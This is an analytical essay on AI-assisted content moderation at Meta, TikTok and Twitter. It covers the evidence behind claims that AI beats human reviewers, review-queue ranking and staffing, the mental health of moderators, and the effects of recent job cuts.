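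Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) reports the first results. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught, and a third system cut user reports of impersonation of high-profile people by 80%. Meta compares its AI with its "most experienced reviewers" before letting it make real decisions.

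If people and AI judged the same solicitation posts, the people must have caught fewer than half of the violations, since the AI can't have caught more than all of them. That would be surprisingly low compared with the 97% in the brand-safety study. If the AI instead scanned posts that never reached a reviewer, the comparison reflects the number of posts examined as well as the quality of judgment. The 5,000 scams could also reflect wider coverage, and Meta doesn't say how many legitimate messages were stopped along with them. A fall in user reports is even weaker evidence, because it could also happen if users got tired of reporting.

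Meta gave broader figures in November, after the Guardian reported employees' criticism of the change. According to a company statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), its newer systems made an average of 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

Both percentages are relative, so they can't be used to tell how accurate the AI or the reviewers are. Finding 10% more violations could mean a rise in recall from 20% to 22% or from 90% to 99%. "Mistakes" could mean wrongful removals, the share of removals that are wrong, or wrongful removals and misses together. Suppose reviewers find 600 of 1,000 violations and wrongly remove 67 innocent posts. The AI would then find 660 violations and wrongly remove 58, 63 or 66 posts, depending on the definition. Under the last definition, nearly all of the improvement comes from finding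 more violations, and almost as many innocent posts are removed as before.

Moderation can also get worse for some groups while the average improves. If mistakes fell by 20% on the content that used to produce four-fifths of them and rose by 15% on the rest, the total would still be 13% lower. The employees' complaints would fit this pattern. They described systems that struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and teams cut to two-thirds or half of their former size. Their accounts suggest where to look for worse results, but they don't measure error rates, since staff hear mostly about cases that went wrong.

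The source of the reference labels matters most. Suppose reviewers and an AI each misjudge 60 of 1,000 posts. The experts who supply the reference labels misread one rule and get 20 of the posts wrong. The AI learned from those experts' decisions and repeats all 20 errors, so the test counts only 40 of its 60 mistakes. The reviewers repeat ten of the experts' errors, which the test misses, but they judge the other ten posts correctly, which the test counts as mistakes, so their total stays at 60. The AI appears to make a third fewer mistakes than the reviewers, although the two are equally accurate.

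To make its comparison interpretable, Meta would have to publish:

- who made the reference labels, whether they saw either decision first, and whether the AI had trained on their judgments
- how it drew the posts, and what share of them broke the rules
- whether people and AI judged the same posts with the same context, and how long the people had
- true and false positives and negatives for each side, by policy and language, with confidence intervals
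- which reviewers took part, and whether they knew it was a test

Independent experts can find out whether the AI or the human reviewers make fewer mistakes by judging only the posts on which the two disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those posts don't affect the comparison. If they disagree on 5% of 20,000 posts, the experts would judge 1,000, without knowing which answer came from the AI. The experts could then judge a random sample of the other 19,000 to estimate how often both were wrong.

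## Ordering and sizing the review queue

Even accurate reviewers can only help with the posts they see. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Meta ranks its review queue, reports that about 15,000 people reviewed just over 2 million items a day for the company in 2021. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites a figure of about 60 billion posts a month on Facebook in 2023. At those rates, people see about one post in 1,000. The platform has to decide which items enter the queue, in what order people review them, how many people judge each one, and what happens to the items nobody reaches.

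In an invented example, software flags 100,000 items a day and sorts them into three bands by score. One hundred reviewers each work six hours a day and spend one minute on each item, so they make 36,000 decisions a day. They start with the highest scores.

| Band | Items | Share violating | Violations | Items reviewed | Violations reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |
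| Middle | 20,000 | 15% | 3,000 | 16,000 | 2,400 |
| Low | 60,000 | 3% | 1,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 12.8% | 12,800 | 36,000 | 10,400 |

If reviewers catch 85% of the violations they see, they remove 8,840. If the same reviewers worked through the queue in random order, they would reach only 4,608 violations and remove about 3,920, so ranking more than doubles the number they catch. With ranking, 3,960 violations are still up at the end of the day, of which reviewers approved 1,560 and never saw the other 2,400.

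### What enters the queue

Lowering the threshold for entry would not help this platform, because the new items would join the low band, which nobody reaches. Automatic decisions help only if they replace work that people would otherwise have done. In the example, automatically clearing 10,000 items from the low band would save reviewers no time, but automatically deciding 10,000 items from the high band would let them review the last 4,000 items in the middle band and 6,000 in the low one, which together contain another 780 violations. LinkedIn's software decides about 10% of queued content by itself, at a precision the company calls better than a typical human reviewer's, according to Social Media Today.

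Makhijani and colleagues describe a simulated process at Facebook that periodically checks posts and queues those that meet criteria for content type, views so far and classifier score. A post that has too few views to qualify at first can therefore enter the queue later, once more people have seen it.

### Ranking by more than probability

Facebook's reviewers once worked through reports in chronological order. By 2020 the company was ranking posts by how fast they spread, how much harm they could do and how likely they were to break a rule, according to King and Gotimer. Meta still lists those three factors, and its *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) gives posts related to terrorism and suicide as examples of content that could cause harm offline. A Facebook product manager quoted in VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content* expected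 more automation for less severe violations, especially in posts that weren't spreading quickly.

These disclosures name the factors but don't give their weights or the share of flagged posts that nobody reviews. The technical papers don't show the scale either. Makhijani and colleagues obscured the numbers on their charts to protect company information.

A simple way to combine the factors is

value per minute = probability of violation × severity × expected future views / minutes to review

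Makhijani and colleagues use a similar quantity, which they call review value. Avadhanula and colleagues add a constant to the predicted views, so that severe violations with a small audience still get reviewed. Here are four invented posts, with and without a constant of 1,000 views:

| Post | Probability | Severity | Future views | Minutes | Value per minute | With the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
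| Insult | 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Threat in a private message | 60% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6,006 |
| Public threat | 30% | 10 | 500 | 1 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Possibly violent video | 20% | 3 | 50,000 | 5 | 6,000 | 6,120 |

The formula ranks the video first and the insult last, whereas ranking by probability alone does the opposite. Without the constant, the private threat would be last instead of second. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) describes a similar reversal in queues of AI-generated answers. It also takes into account whether a reviewer could do anything about the error.

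The right order also depends on what happens to posts that nobody reviews. If they stay up, review is most useful where a violation is most likely. But if software removes every unreviewed post it scores above 50%, reviewing a post with a 40% chance of violating is much more useful than reviewing one with a 95% chance, which the software will probably get right. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studies the second case and measures a queue by its "review efficiency", the share of items sent to people that the software would have got wrong.

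### Putting several classifiers on one scale

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often posts break the rule, so that 40% of the posts it scores at 0.4 are violations. Many classifiers are not calibrated. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020) found that the raw scores of two widely used classifiers agreed poorly with human judgments of tweets sent to British election candidates. To correct this, it adjusted the scores using newly labelled tweets.

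Poor calibration does little harm if one classifier ranks the queue by score alone, since rescaling its scores leaves the order unchanged. It matters when several classifiers send posts to the same reviewers. Suppose a hate-speech model gives 1,000 posts a score of 0.8, although 20% of them violate the rules, and a nudity model gives another 1,000 a score of 0.5, although 60% do. Reviewers with time for 1,000 posts would find 200 violations if they followed the raw scores and 600 if they followed calibrated ones (assuming they catch every violation they see). Calibration also helps when people check a model's labels. In the data-labelling tests in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), one method of choosing which labels to check saved more human effort once the researchers had calibrated the model's confidence.

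Meta first dealt with competing classifiers by giving each type of violation a fixed number of reviewers. It then moved to a single model for all types, which was more accurate overall but less precise for some violations than a specialised model. Avadhanula and colleagues describe the replacement, which works in four steps:

1. Every available classifier scores the post.
2. For each classifier, the system divides the range of scores into bins. It uses reviewers' recent decisions to estimate how severe the posts in each bin turned out to be, and rescales the score accordingly.
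3. The highest rescaled score becomes the post's predicted severity, which the system combines with predicted views.
4. The system updates its estimates every five minutes and gives older decisions less weight.

Meta can add crude classifiers quickly because its ranking system learns from reviewers' decisions how much weight to give each one. For example, after the final of the 2021 European football championship, people posted racist comments about Black players using emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta deployed a model that flagged posts containing both the emojis and talk of football.

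In an August 2021 test, reviewers handled 963,908 jobs ranked by the new system and 1,184,526 ranked by the single model. With the same reviewer capacity, the new system raised "integrity value", a total weighted by severity and predicted views, by 13%. The 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to about twice the estimate. Avadhanula and colleagues calculate that the old system would need about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new system's integrity value.

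A few widely viewed posts can add more to the total than thousands of obscure ones, so the 13% gain doesn't mean that 13% more violations were removed. It is also hard to isolate the effect of changing one queue in such experiments because, as Makhijani and colleagues warn, reviewers work on several queues and a change to one can affect another. The account of the test contains no explanation of how Meta prevented this.

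### How many people judge each item

Having a second reviewer check a post prevents mistakes but leaves less time for other posts. The table applies three procedures to the example, assuming that each reviewer wrongly removes 5% of innocent posts and that reviewers make their errors independently.

| Procedure | Items reviewed | Violations removed | Innocent posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 36,000 | 8,840 | 1,280 |
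| A second reviewer must confirm each removal | 27,350 | 6,577 | 46 |
| Three review every item and the majority decides | 12,000 | 4,508 | 52 |

Confirming removals beats a majority of three on both counts because it doesn't use extra reviews on posts that the first person approved. Compared with a single reviewer, it prevents 1,234 wrongful removals but misses 2,263 more violations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the rule. Real reviewers share some misunderstandings, so the actual reduction in wrongful removals would be smaller. According to Makhijani and colleagues, Facebook's statistical system, CLARA, estimates individual reviewers' error rates and accounts for them when combining their decisions.

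### Faster decisions and longer waits

If the platform in the example asks its reviewers to spend 50 seconds on each item instead of 60, they make 43,200 decisions. They finish the middle band, start on the low one and reach 11,096 violations instead of 10,400. But if working faster lowers their sensitivity from 85% to 78%, they catch about 8,655 violations, which is 185 fewer than at 60 seconds per item.

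The faster pace adds 7,200 reviews, a 20% increase, but these cover only 696 more violations because the best-ranked items were already covered. At 78% sensitivity, reviewers catch 543 of those but miss another 728 among the 10,400 violations they would have seen anyway, so they catch 185 fewer overall. They would need a sensitivity of 79.7% to catch as many as before. Wrongful removals also rise from 1,280 to about 1,605, even if reviewers still remove only 5% of innocent posts. A dashboard that counted only decisions would show the change as an improvement.

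Reviewers may also speed up without being told to. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI output while other tasks wait behind it. In the model, a reviewer examines a draft carefully only if its risk of error seems high enough to justify delaying the rest of the queue. As the queue grows, this risk threshold rises, and the reviewer only glances at more of the drafts. The threshold falls when an undetected error would do more harm or when careful checking is more effective. The result is theoretical, but a platform could test it by comparing reviewers' sensitivity to seeded items on busy and quiet days.

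A small increase in work can make a review queue much slower. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one of Facebook's queues to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. The work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, which raised utilisation (the share of available time spent on jobs) from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from entering the queue to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343, or about 22 minutes. The work grew by only 3%, but this used up nearly all the spare time the team needs to catch up after a burst of posts. Keeping reviewers almost fully busy therefore leaves violating posts up for longer while they wait for review.

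### The items nobody reaches

In the example, 64,000 items remain in the queue at the end of the day, and 2,400 of them break the rules. If the platform removed them all, it would delete 61,600 posts that break no rules. If it carried them over, the next day's high-scoring items would go ahead of them, and the backlog would grow by 64,000 a day. In practice most of these items have to expire, and the platform needs a rule for whether to leave them up, demote them or let software decide. Whichever it chooses, the violations left up belong in its count of misses, even though no reviewer made a mistake.

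Strict ranking can also leave whole queues unreviewed, because people who can work on two queues always take from the more important one and may never reach the other. For one market, Makhijani and colleagues simulated an alternative in which 60% of requests for work drew from two groups of queues and 40% from a third. Strict ranking produced more review value when there were few reviewers, but the split did better when there were more. Another of their formulas raises an item's priority the longer it waits, which reduces missed deadlines but delays urgent cases.

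Lykouris and Weng asked when software should send a post to human reviewers if those reviewers are busy. The usual design sends every post between two fixed thresholds to review, and they identify two weaknesses in it. First, reviewer numbers and posting volumes fluctuate, so fixed thresholds overload the queue at some hours and leave reviewers idle at others. Second, posts from a category with borderline average harm aren't always the ones that most need review. A category of posts that are nearly all mildly unpleasant may need less review than one made up mostly of harmless jokes with an occasional serious threat.

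Their method admits a post to the queue if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

where r is the harm per hour that the software's better guess would be expected to cause, ℓ is the number of hours people will view the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a weight. Suppose each wrong decision does one unit of harm per hour, posts stay in view for 24 hours and β is 10. For a category in which half the posts violate, r is 0.5 and the software sends posts to review until more than 120 are waiting. For one in which 5% violate, it stops once more than 12 are waiting. After that the software decides new posts by itself until the queue shortens.

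In a simulation, Lykouris and Weng gave reviewers enough capacity for about 63% of incoming posts on average and cut that capacity sharply in one-fifth of the periods. Their method performed close to a theoretical benchmark for the available staff. Five simpler policies did much worse, including one that adjusted to changing staff numbers but ignored the length of the queue. The simpler policies' losses grew in proportion to how long posts stayed in view.

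In the model, reviewers never make mistakes. At a reviewer sensitivity of 85%, the rule overestimates the value of each review, and where software is more accurate than people, a review can make the decision worse. Lykouris and Weng list imperfect reviewers as an open problem.

### Keeping a random share

A platform that reviews only high-scoring posts learns nothing new about the rest. Suppose a new insult spreads and the classifier puts posts containing it in the low band, where the predicted violation rate is 3%. Half of the posts containing the insult actually violate the rules. Retraining on reviewers' decisions won't correct the error, because nobody reviews those posts.

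Lykouris and Weng simulated an extreme case with two types of post. Half of the first type were harmful, as were 95% of the second, which stayed in view for a tenth as long. A common learning method, which estimates the value of review generously for posts it knows little about, never sent a post of the second type to a person. The queue for the first type was always longer, so reviewers kept working on it, and the software never learned that the second type was harmful. Reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose type the software couldn't yet classify confidently fixed this, and the software learned early on that the second type was harmful.

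A simpler remedy is to have reviewers spend a small part of their time on randomly chosen items. Suppose the platform in the example moves 2% of its daily decisions, or 720 reviews, from the middle band to random items in the low band. Reviewers then see 108 fewer violations in the middle band and about 22 more in the low band. Allowing for the violations they miss, they catch about 73 fewer in total, less than 1% of the 8,840. After a week the platform has 5,040 labels from the low band, enough to estimate its 3% violation rate to within half a percentage point (before any correction for reviewers' errors). To learn about posts that never enter the queue, the platform must sample those as well.

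Meta's ranking system targets its exploration by adding a margin for uncertainty to each classifier's estimate. The margin is larger where reviewers have supplied fewer labels. This should improve the classifiers faster than random sampling does. But it gathers labels where the existing classifiers are uncertain, so the share of violations among the labeled posts doesn't estimate the share among all posts. A platform that wants both better classifiers and an unbiased estimate of its error rate also needs to review some randomly chosen posts.

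### Would more moderators be enough?

Tonneau and colleagues, whose audit found most hateful tweets still up after five months, also simulated what a larger review team could have done. They first tested whether software could moderate without human reviewers, and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a language model released after the tweets were collected, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many false alarms were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group. The older classifiers still ranked tweets well enough to guide reviewers, since half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores.

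In the simulated queue, the number of tweets reviewed each day is

moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

The simulation assumes 100 tweets an hour, an eight-hour day and three reviewers per tweet. It ranks tweets by the classifier's score multiplied by log(1 + engagement), where engagement means the likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. It measures the share of engagement with hateful tweets that review would prevent.

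With the staff Twitter had reported, review would have prevented 24.5% of this exposure on average across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. These figures may understate what the company could have prevented in September 2022, because the staff numbers date from October 2023, after large job cuts. Tonneau and colleagues also assumed that 31% of moderators worked on hate speech, based on a figure for 2024.

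Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue (interval 0.3% to 1.7%), or $66 million. Reviewing 80% of hateful English tweets, regardless of engagement, would have cost 8.2% of revenue. The difference is large because the top 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement, and two-thirds received none in the first ten minutes. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would have cost 7.9% of revenue. By comparison, the maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is 10% of global turnover.

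The estimate is weakest in how it treats engagement. The simulation ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although it happened before the tweets could be ranked. The result is useful only if early engagement predicts later engagement well. A tweet that nobody has liked after ten minutes gets a ranking score of zero, however hateful it is, and the simulation counts no harm if it spreads an hour later. A real queue would have to predict later views, and every minute of waiting would reduce what it could prevent.

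The simulation also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Tonneau and colleagues describe three reviewers per tweet as a cautious choice and calculate that using one would cut the English cost to 0.4% of revenue. But a single reviewer would wrongly remove many more tweets. Suppose 45 of every 1,000 reviewed tweets are hateful, roughly the share in the top 3.2% of scores, and each reviewer catches 85% of hateful tweets and wrongly removes 5% of the rest. A single reviewer would remove 38 hateful tweets and 48 permitted ones. A majority of three would remove 42 hateful tweets and 7 permitted ones if their errors were independent. Three reviewers might do worse than this, because the simulation's annotators agreed only moderately on what was hateful and the prevalence effect could make reviewers miss more hate.

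The assumed speed looks optimistic compared with Meta's figures. If 15,000 people reviewed 2 million items a day and each worked five days a week, they averaged about 187 items per working day, or 23 an hour. Those items included videos, and some reviewers presumably had other duties, so reviewing short tweets should be faster. But cost is inversely proportional to speed, so at 25 tweets an hour, the English estimate would be 5.2% of revenue.

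Wages could move the estimate in either direction. Tonneau and colleagues used $20 an hour for English and adjusted it for local prices elsewhere, down to $4.53 for Arabic. They left out management, training and equipment. If those doubled the cost of labour, the English figure would be 2.6%, although a company could offset some of the increase by hiring English-speaking moderators in countries with lower wages. Either the slower pace or the doubled labour cost alone would leave the estimate well below the 10% maximum fine, but together they would raise it to 10.4%.

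## Moderators' working conditions and the quality of decisions

Content review is fast, repetitive and often disturbing, but simulations of larger review teams assume that every reviewer judges a fixed number of posts an hour, equally well all day. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, describe how platforms buy content review from outsourcing firms, often in countries with low minimum wages and few labour protections. A platform may reportedly pay one contractor up to $500 million a year.

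### The job

Gonzalez and Matias collected press reports of daily quotas that ranged from 100 to 1,000 items. On one platform, moderators had to review 900 videos a day, with 15 seconds for each. Another expected a decision every 55 seconds, which supposedly came to 500 to 1,000 a shift, but eight hours at that speed allow only about 520. Meta's totals for 2021 work out to about 187 items per reviewer per working day, so the highest quotas are probably not typical.

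*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence et al., 2024) reports that moderators may have to be right in more than 95% of cases. At 1,000 items a shift, that target allows fewer than 50 mistakes. When violations are rare, a moderator who has fallen behind can catch up by approving posts unread and still meet the target.

Moderators' pay varies widely. Time magazine reported in 2022 that some moderators at Sama, a Kenyan contractor that reviewed Facebook posts, took home as little as $1.50 an hour. The 185 moderators suing Meta, Sama and another contractor allege that they earned less than colleagues in Europe and the United States and lacked proper medical cover, according to The Standard's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Confidentiality agreements can prevent moderators from describing such conditions, so court papers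 are an important source. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* uses affidavits, internal emails and the confidentiality agreements to describe the allegations of 30 former workers.

Some languages have very few moderators. In its first DSA report, in late 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators with expertise in English, 81 in German, and one each in Dutch and Polish.

### Diagnoses and survey scores

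Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. Lawyers filed his reports in court in December 2024, according to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024). In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya wrote that many of the moderators were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped the work.

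A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence that a particular person is ill than a questionnaire is. But these diagnoses don't give a rate for moderators in general, because Kanyanya examined people for a lawsuit, and moderators who were well had less reason to take part. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes PTSD in one moderator treated in Barcelona, which shows that the illness can occur, but not how often.

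Surveys can reach more people, but they measure symptoms and don't diagnose illness. Spence and colleagues used the CORE-10, which has ten questions about the past week and is scored from 0 to 40. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at a single company.

| | Open online survey | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Who completed the CORE-10 | 188 volunteers | 160 of about 200 moderators |
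| Healthy range | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| Score of 13 or more, associated with depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Low wellbeing, on a separate scale | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Spence and colleagues recruited moderators through professional networks and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. The response rate is therefore unknown, and distressed moderators may have been more likely to answer. The company survey is more reliable because 80% of the staff responded. The true share of staff with moderate to severe distress would be 19.5% if none of the roughly 40 who didn't respond had it, and 39.5% if all of them did. Neither survey included people who had already quit.

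It is harder to tell how much of the distress the job caused. About 15% of people in ordinary community samples score low on the wellbeing scale, roughly half the share among moderators. But most of the company's moderators were young men in Asia, and Gonzalez and Matias found serious gaps in how such questionnaires had been tested in the regions where moderators commonly work. Half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support to moderation said the move had improved their wellbeing.

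Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Exposure may cause distress, but people who are already distressed may also find more of the content upsetting. In the earlier survey, the link with exposure was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. Better management might therefore protect moderators, although a survey conducted at a single point in time can't prove this.

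Only a study that follows moderators over time can show whether their mental health gets worse. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs the researchers and gave the moderators resilience training. The moderators' average score for secondary traumatic stress (PTSD-like symptoms from other people's trauma) hardly changed, going from 21.1 on a scale of 10 to 50 in the first three months of employment to 21.2 after about a year.

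However, only 131 of the 311 had a score at the end. Their average rose from 20.2 to 21.2, while the 180 without a final score had started at about 21.8. The overall average stayed flat partly because these higher scores were missing from the final average. The one-point rise was small and not statistically significant, and without a control group the study can't show what effect the training had.

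### Blurred images and softened words

Employers can try to reduce the harm by changing what moderators see. In the most realistic trial, *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan had moderators in Google's own review queues work normally for two weeks and then with greyscale or blurred images for two more. Greyscale raised moderators' positive mood, while blurring lowered it and irritated them. Neither significantly reduced accuracy.

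In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested six displays on crowd workers, each of whom judged nine images. Some displays had a fixed blur, and others let workers reveal the image by using a slider, clicking or moving the mouse over it.

| Display | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
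| Strong fixed blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

Hovering looks best, since it preserved accuracy and the fewest people expected the work to drain them. None of the designs significantly changed the time people took. But judging by the percentages, each display received only about 30 to 40 answers, and a task of about 14 minutes can't show the effects of months of exposure. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower with the slider, a difference that was not statistically significant but would matter to someone with a 95% target.

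In a less encouraging trial, *Exploring Intervention Techniques for Psychological Protection and Task Sustainability*, Lee, Seo and Song (2025) found that blurring and greyscale tended to lower accuracy among 200 crowd workers. Motivational texts and videos worked better because fewer people abandoned the task. For video moderation, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that turning footage into cartoons, or mixing in positive clips, significantly reduced negative emotions.

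Text needs a different approach because the harm is in the meaning. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment, rewrites offensive phrases, and lets moderators click to see the original. In a test with 80 people who judged 100 comments, accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, and recall rose slightly with the rewritten text. In interviews, people who used the tool described it as a buffer, but their measured mood and fatigue were no better than the control group's. They also rated the comments as less hateful. If a platform deletes severe comments and only hides milder ones, the softened wording could change the penalty even when the moderator correctly spots a violation.

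Some common advice seems ineffective. Guides for journalists suggest imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Protection*, tested this on 202 people in a simulated moderation task and found no effect on mood, anxiety or intrusive thoughts. They also cite recent research in which blurring and greyscale did not reduce harm. Employers have some evidence that adjustable blurring doesn't greatly reduce accuracy, but little evidence that any of these measures protects moderators over a career.

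### How conditions could cause errors

A job can make people ill without making them less accurate, and employers should protect moderators in either case. None of the mental health studies above measured accuracy, so they can't show whether poor conditions also cause errors. Strong evidence would come from a trial that changed moderators' conditions and counted their mistakes. No public trial has done this for pace, shift length or staff turnover, so much of the evidence comes from other occupations.

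Moderate evidence, mostly from medicine, suggests that haste causes errors. In a small 2015 study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, five radiologists made major misses in 10% of scans at their normal speed and in about 27% when they read twice as fast. Moderators may lose less accuracy when rushed, because many posts are easier to judge than a scan, but a 15-second limit leaves little time to check the context of a threat or joke.

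The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Laboratory studies often find that people miss more targets the longer they watch for them. But a British trial of almost 1.2 million women, published by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2016, found no such decline in breast screening. When the second of two readers viewed each batch of mammograms in reverse order, so that the two wouldn't be tired for the same cases, they found no more cancers than when both used the same order. Moderators work for longer and see more disturbing material, so the result may not apply to them.

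The evidence that turnover lowers decision quality is weak, and its effect on the average may be modest. Suppose new moderators catch 75% of violations for their first three months and 85% after that. A team whose members each stay for 20 months would catch 83.5% on average, compared with 82% if they each stay for ten. Turnover would do more damage if the people who left were the only ones who understood a dialect or a local conflict.

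Spence and DeMarco cite interviews in which moderators described desensitisation, cynicism and detachment. A desensitised moderator might let more violations pass, but moderators also report becoming overly watchful, which could lead to more wrongful removals. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Lin, Savio and colleagues, in which exposure to false claims made professional moderators more likely to believe them. The experiment measured belief, not moderation decisions, so the evidence that desensitisation affects decisions is also weak.

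Reviewers make mistakes in languages they don't know well, since they can't recognise a slur they don't understand. Public evidence on how many mistakes this causes is poor, because the DSA doesn't require platforms to report the accuracy of human reviewers. Facebook's high overturn rates in some small languages are for decisions made by software, not by reviewers.

Platforms could test several of these paths with seeded items. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, a platform would need about 900 seeded violations at each of two working speeds. If each reviewer sees 49 seeded violations a month, that takes about 19 reviewers per group for one month, or somewhat more because decisions by the same reviewer are correlated. Assigning reviewers to the two speeds at random would show whether working faster caused the difference. The same records could show how accuracy varies with the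 hour of the shift, length of service and language, but not what causes the variation.

### When reviewers went home in 2020

Sudden cuts in human review provide another kind of evidence, but they show the effects of having fewer people review posts, not the effects of worse working conditions.

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send many reviewers home. YouTube relied more on software and accepted more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer violations. Its figures before and after were roughly as follows:

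| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Appeals grew about as fast as removals, but the share that succeeded doubled. The minimum error rate, which is reinstatements divided by removals, therefore doubled too. This is good evidence that wrongful removals increased, but it doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube had also chosen to remove more of the doubtful videos. YouTube also usually withheld penalties when software removed a video without human review, which gave creators less reason to appeal and may have hidden some mistakes.

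At Facebook, the effect differed by type of content. Actions against posts about suicide and self-injury fell from 1.7 million to about 900,000, which Facebook attributed to having fewer reviewers. If people posted as much of this material as before and precision didn't change, recall fell by almost half. Actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million over the same period, partly because Facebook had extended its automated systems to more languages.

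Losing reviewers affected both Facebook's moderation and the company's ability to measure it. Facebook couldn't always offer appeals that spring, so its appeal figures can't show whether more removals were wrong. It also couldn't calculate the prevalence of nudity or graphic violence for the quarter.

### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for the company for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms miss. TikTok replies that algorithms already do 97% of its moderation.

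TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated technology. In the last quarter of 2025, automation accounted for 87% of about 175 million removals. If both percentages measure the same thing, removals by people fell from about 23 million to under 6 million in half a year. But the newer figure is for automated "detection", which could include videos that software found and people removed.

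Neither percentage measures errors. TikTok's reported accuracy in the EU fell around the time of the London announcement, but TikTok probably also changed how it measured accuracy, so the decline doesn't show that the layoffs caused more errors.

In March 2026, Meta planned to rely less on outside contractors, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In May it announced 8,000 job cuts, including some on the teams that handle harmful content, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. The Financial Times reported that the shift to AI should save billions of dollars a year. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to tests in which its AI made fewer mistakes than people.

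In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran moderation. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper as reporting that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré's article says some teams had two-thirds of their staff left, which understates the cuts. One employee described repeatedly trying to reach certain teams, only to discover that they no longer existed. Others said that wrongly moderated users now had more trouble getting mistakes fixed. Meta replied that users can appeal, and denied that political affiliation influences enforcement.

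A count by the campaign group Repro Uncensored seems to support the employees. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the count depends on which cases reach the group, and it doesn't show how many of the takedowns were wrong. More publicity or more elections could also have raised it.

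Meta's published precision was about the same in mid-2026 as in late 2025 on Facebook, and higher on Instagram. The employees could still be right, because a worldwide average can hide worse decisions in smaller languages, and precision doesn't measure how long users wait for a mistake to be fixed. The figures also end in June, only weeks after Meta announced the job cuts, and the employees were describing conditions in November.

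Several other changes make the comparison harder. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, ended its US fact-checking programme and stopped searching automatically for many less serious violations. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count as misses, so the prevalence of violations can fall without better enforcement. Meta also raised its thresholds for removing posts, which by itself can improve precision while leaving more violations up.

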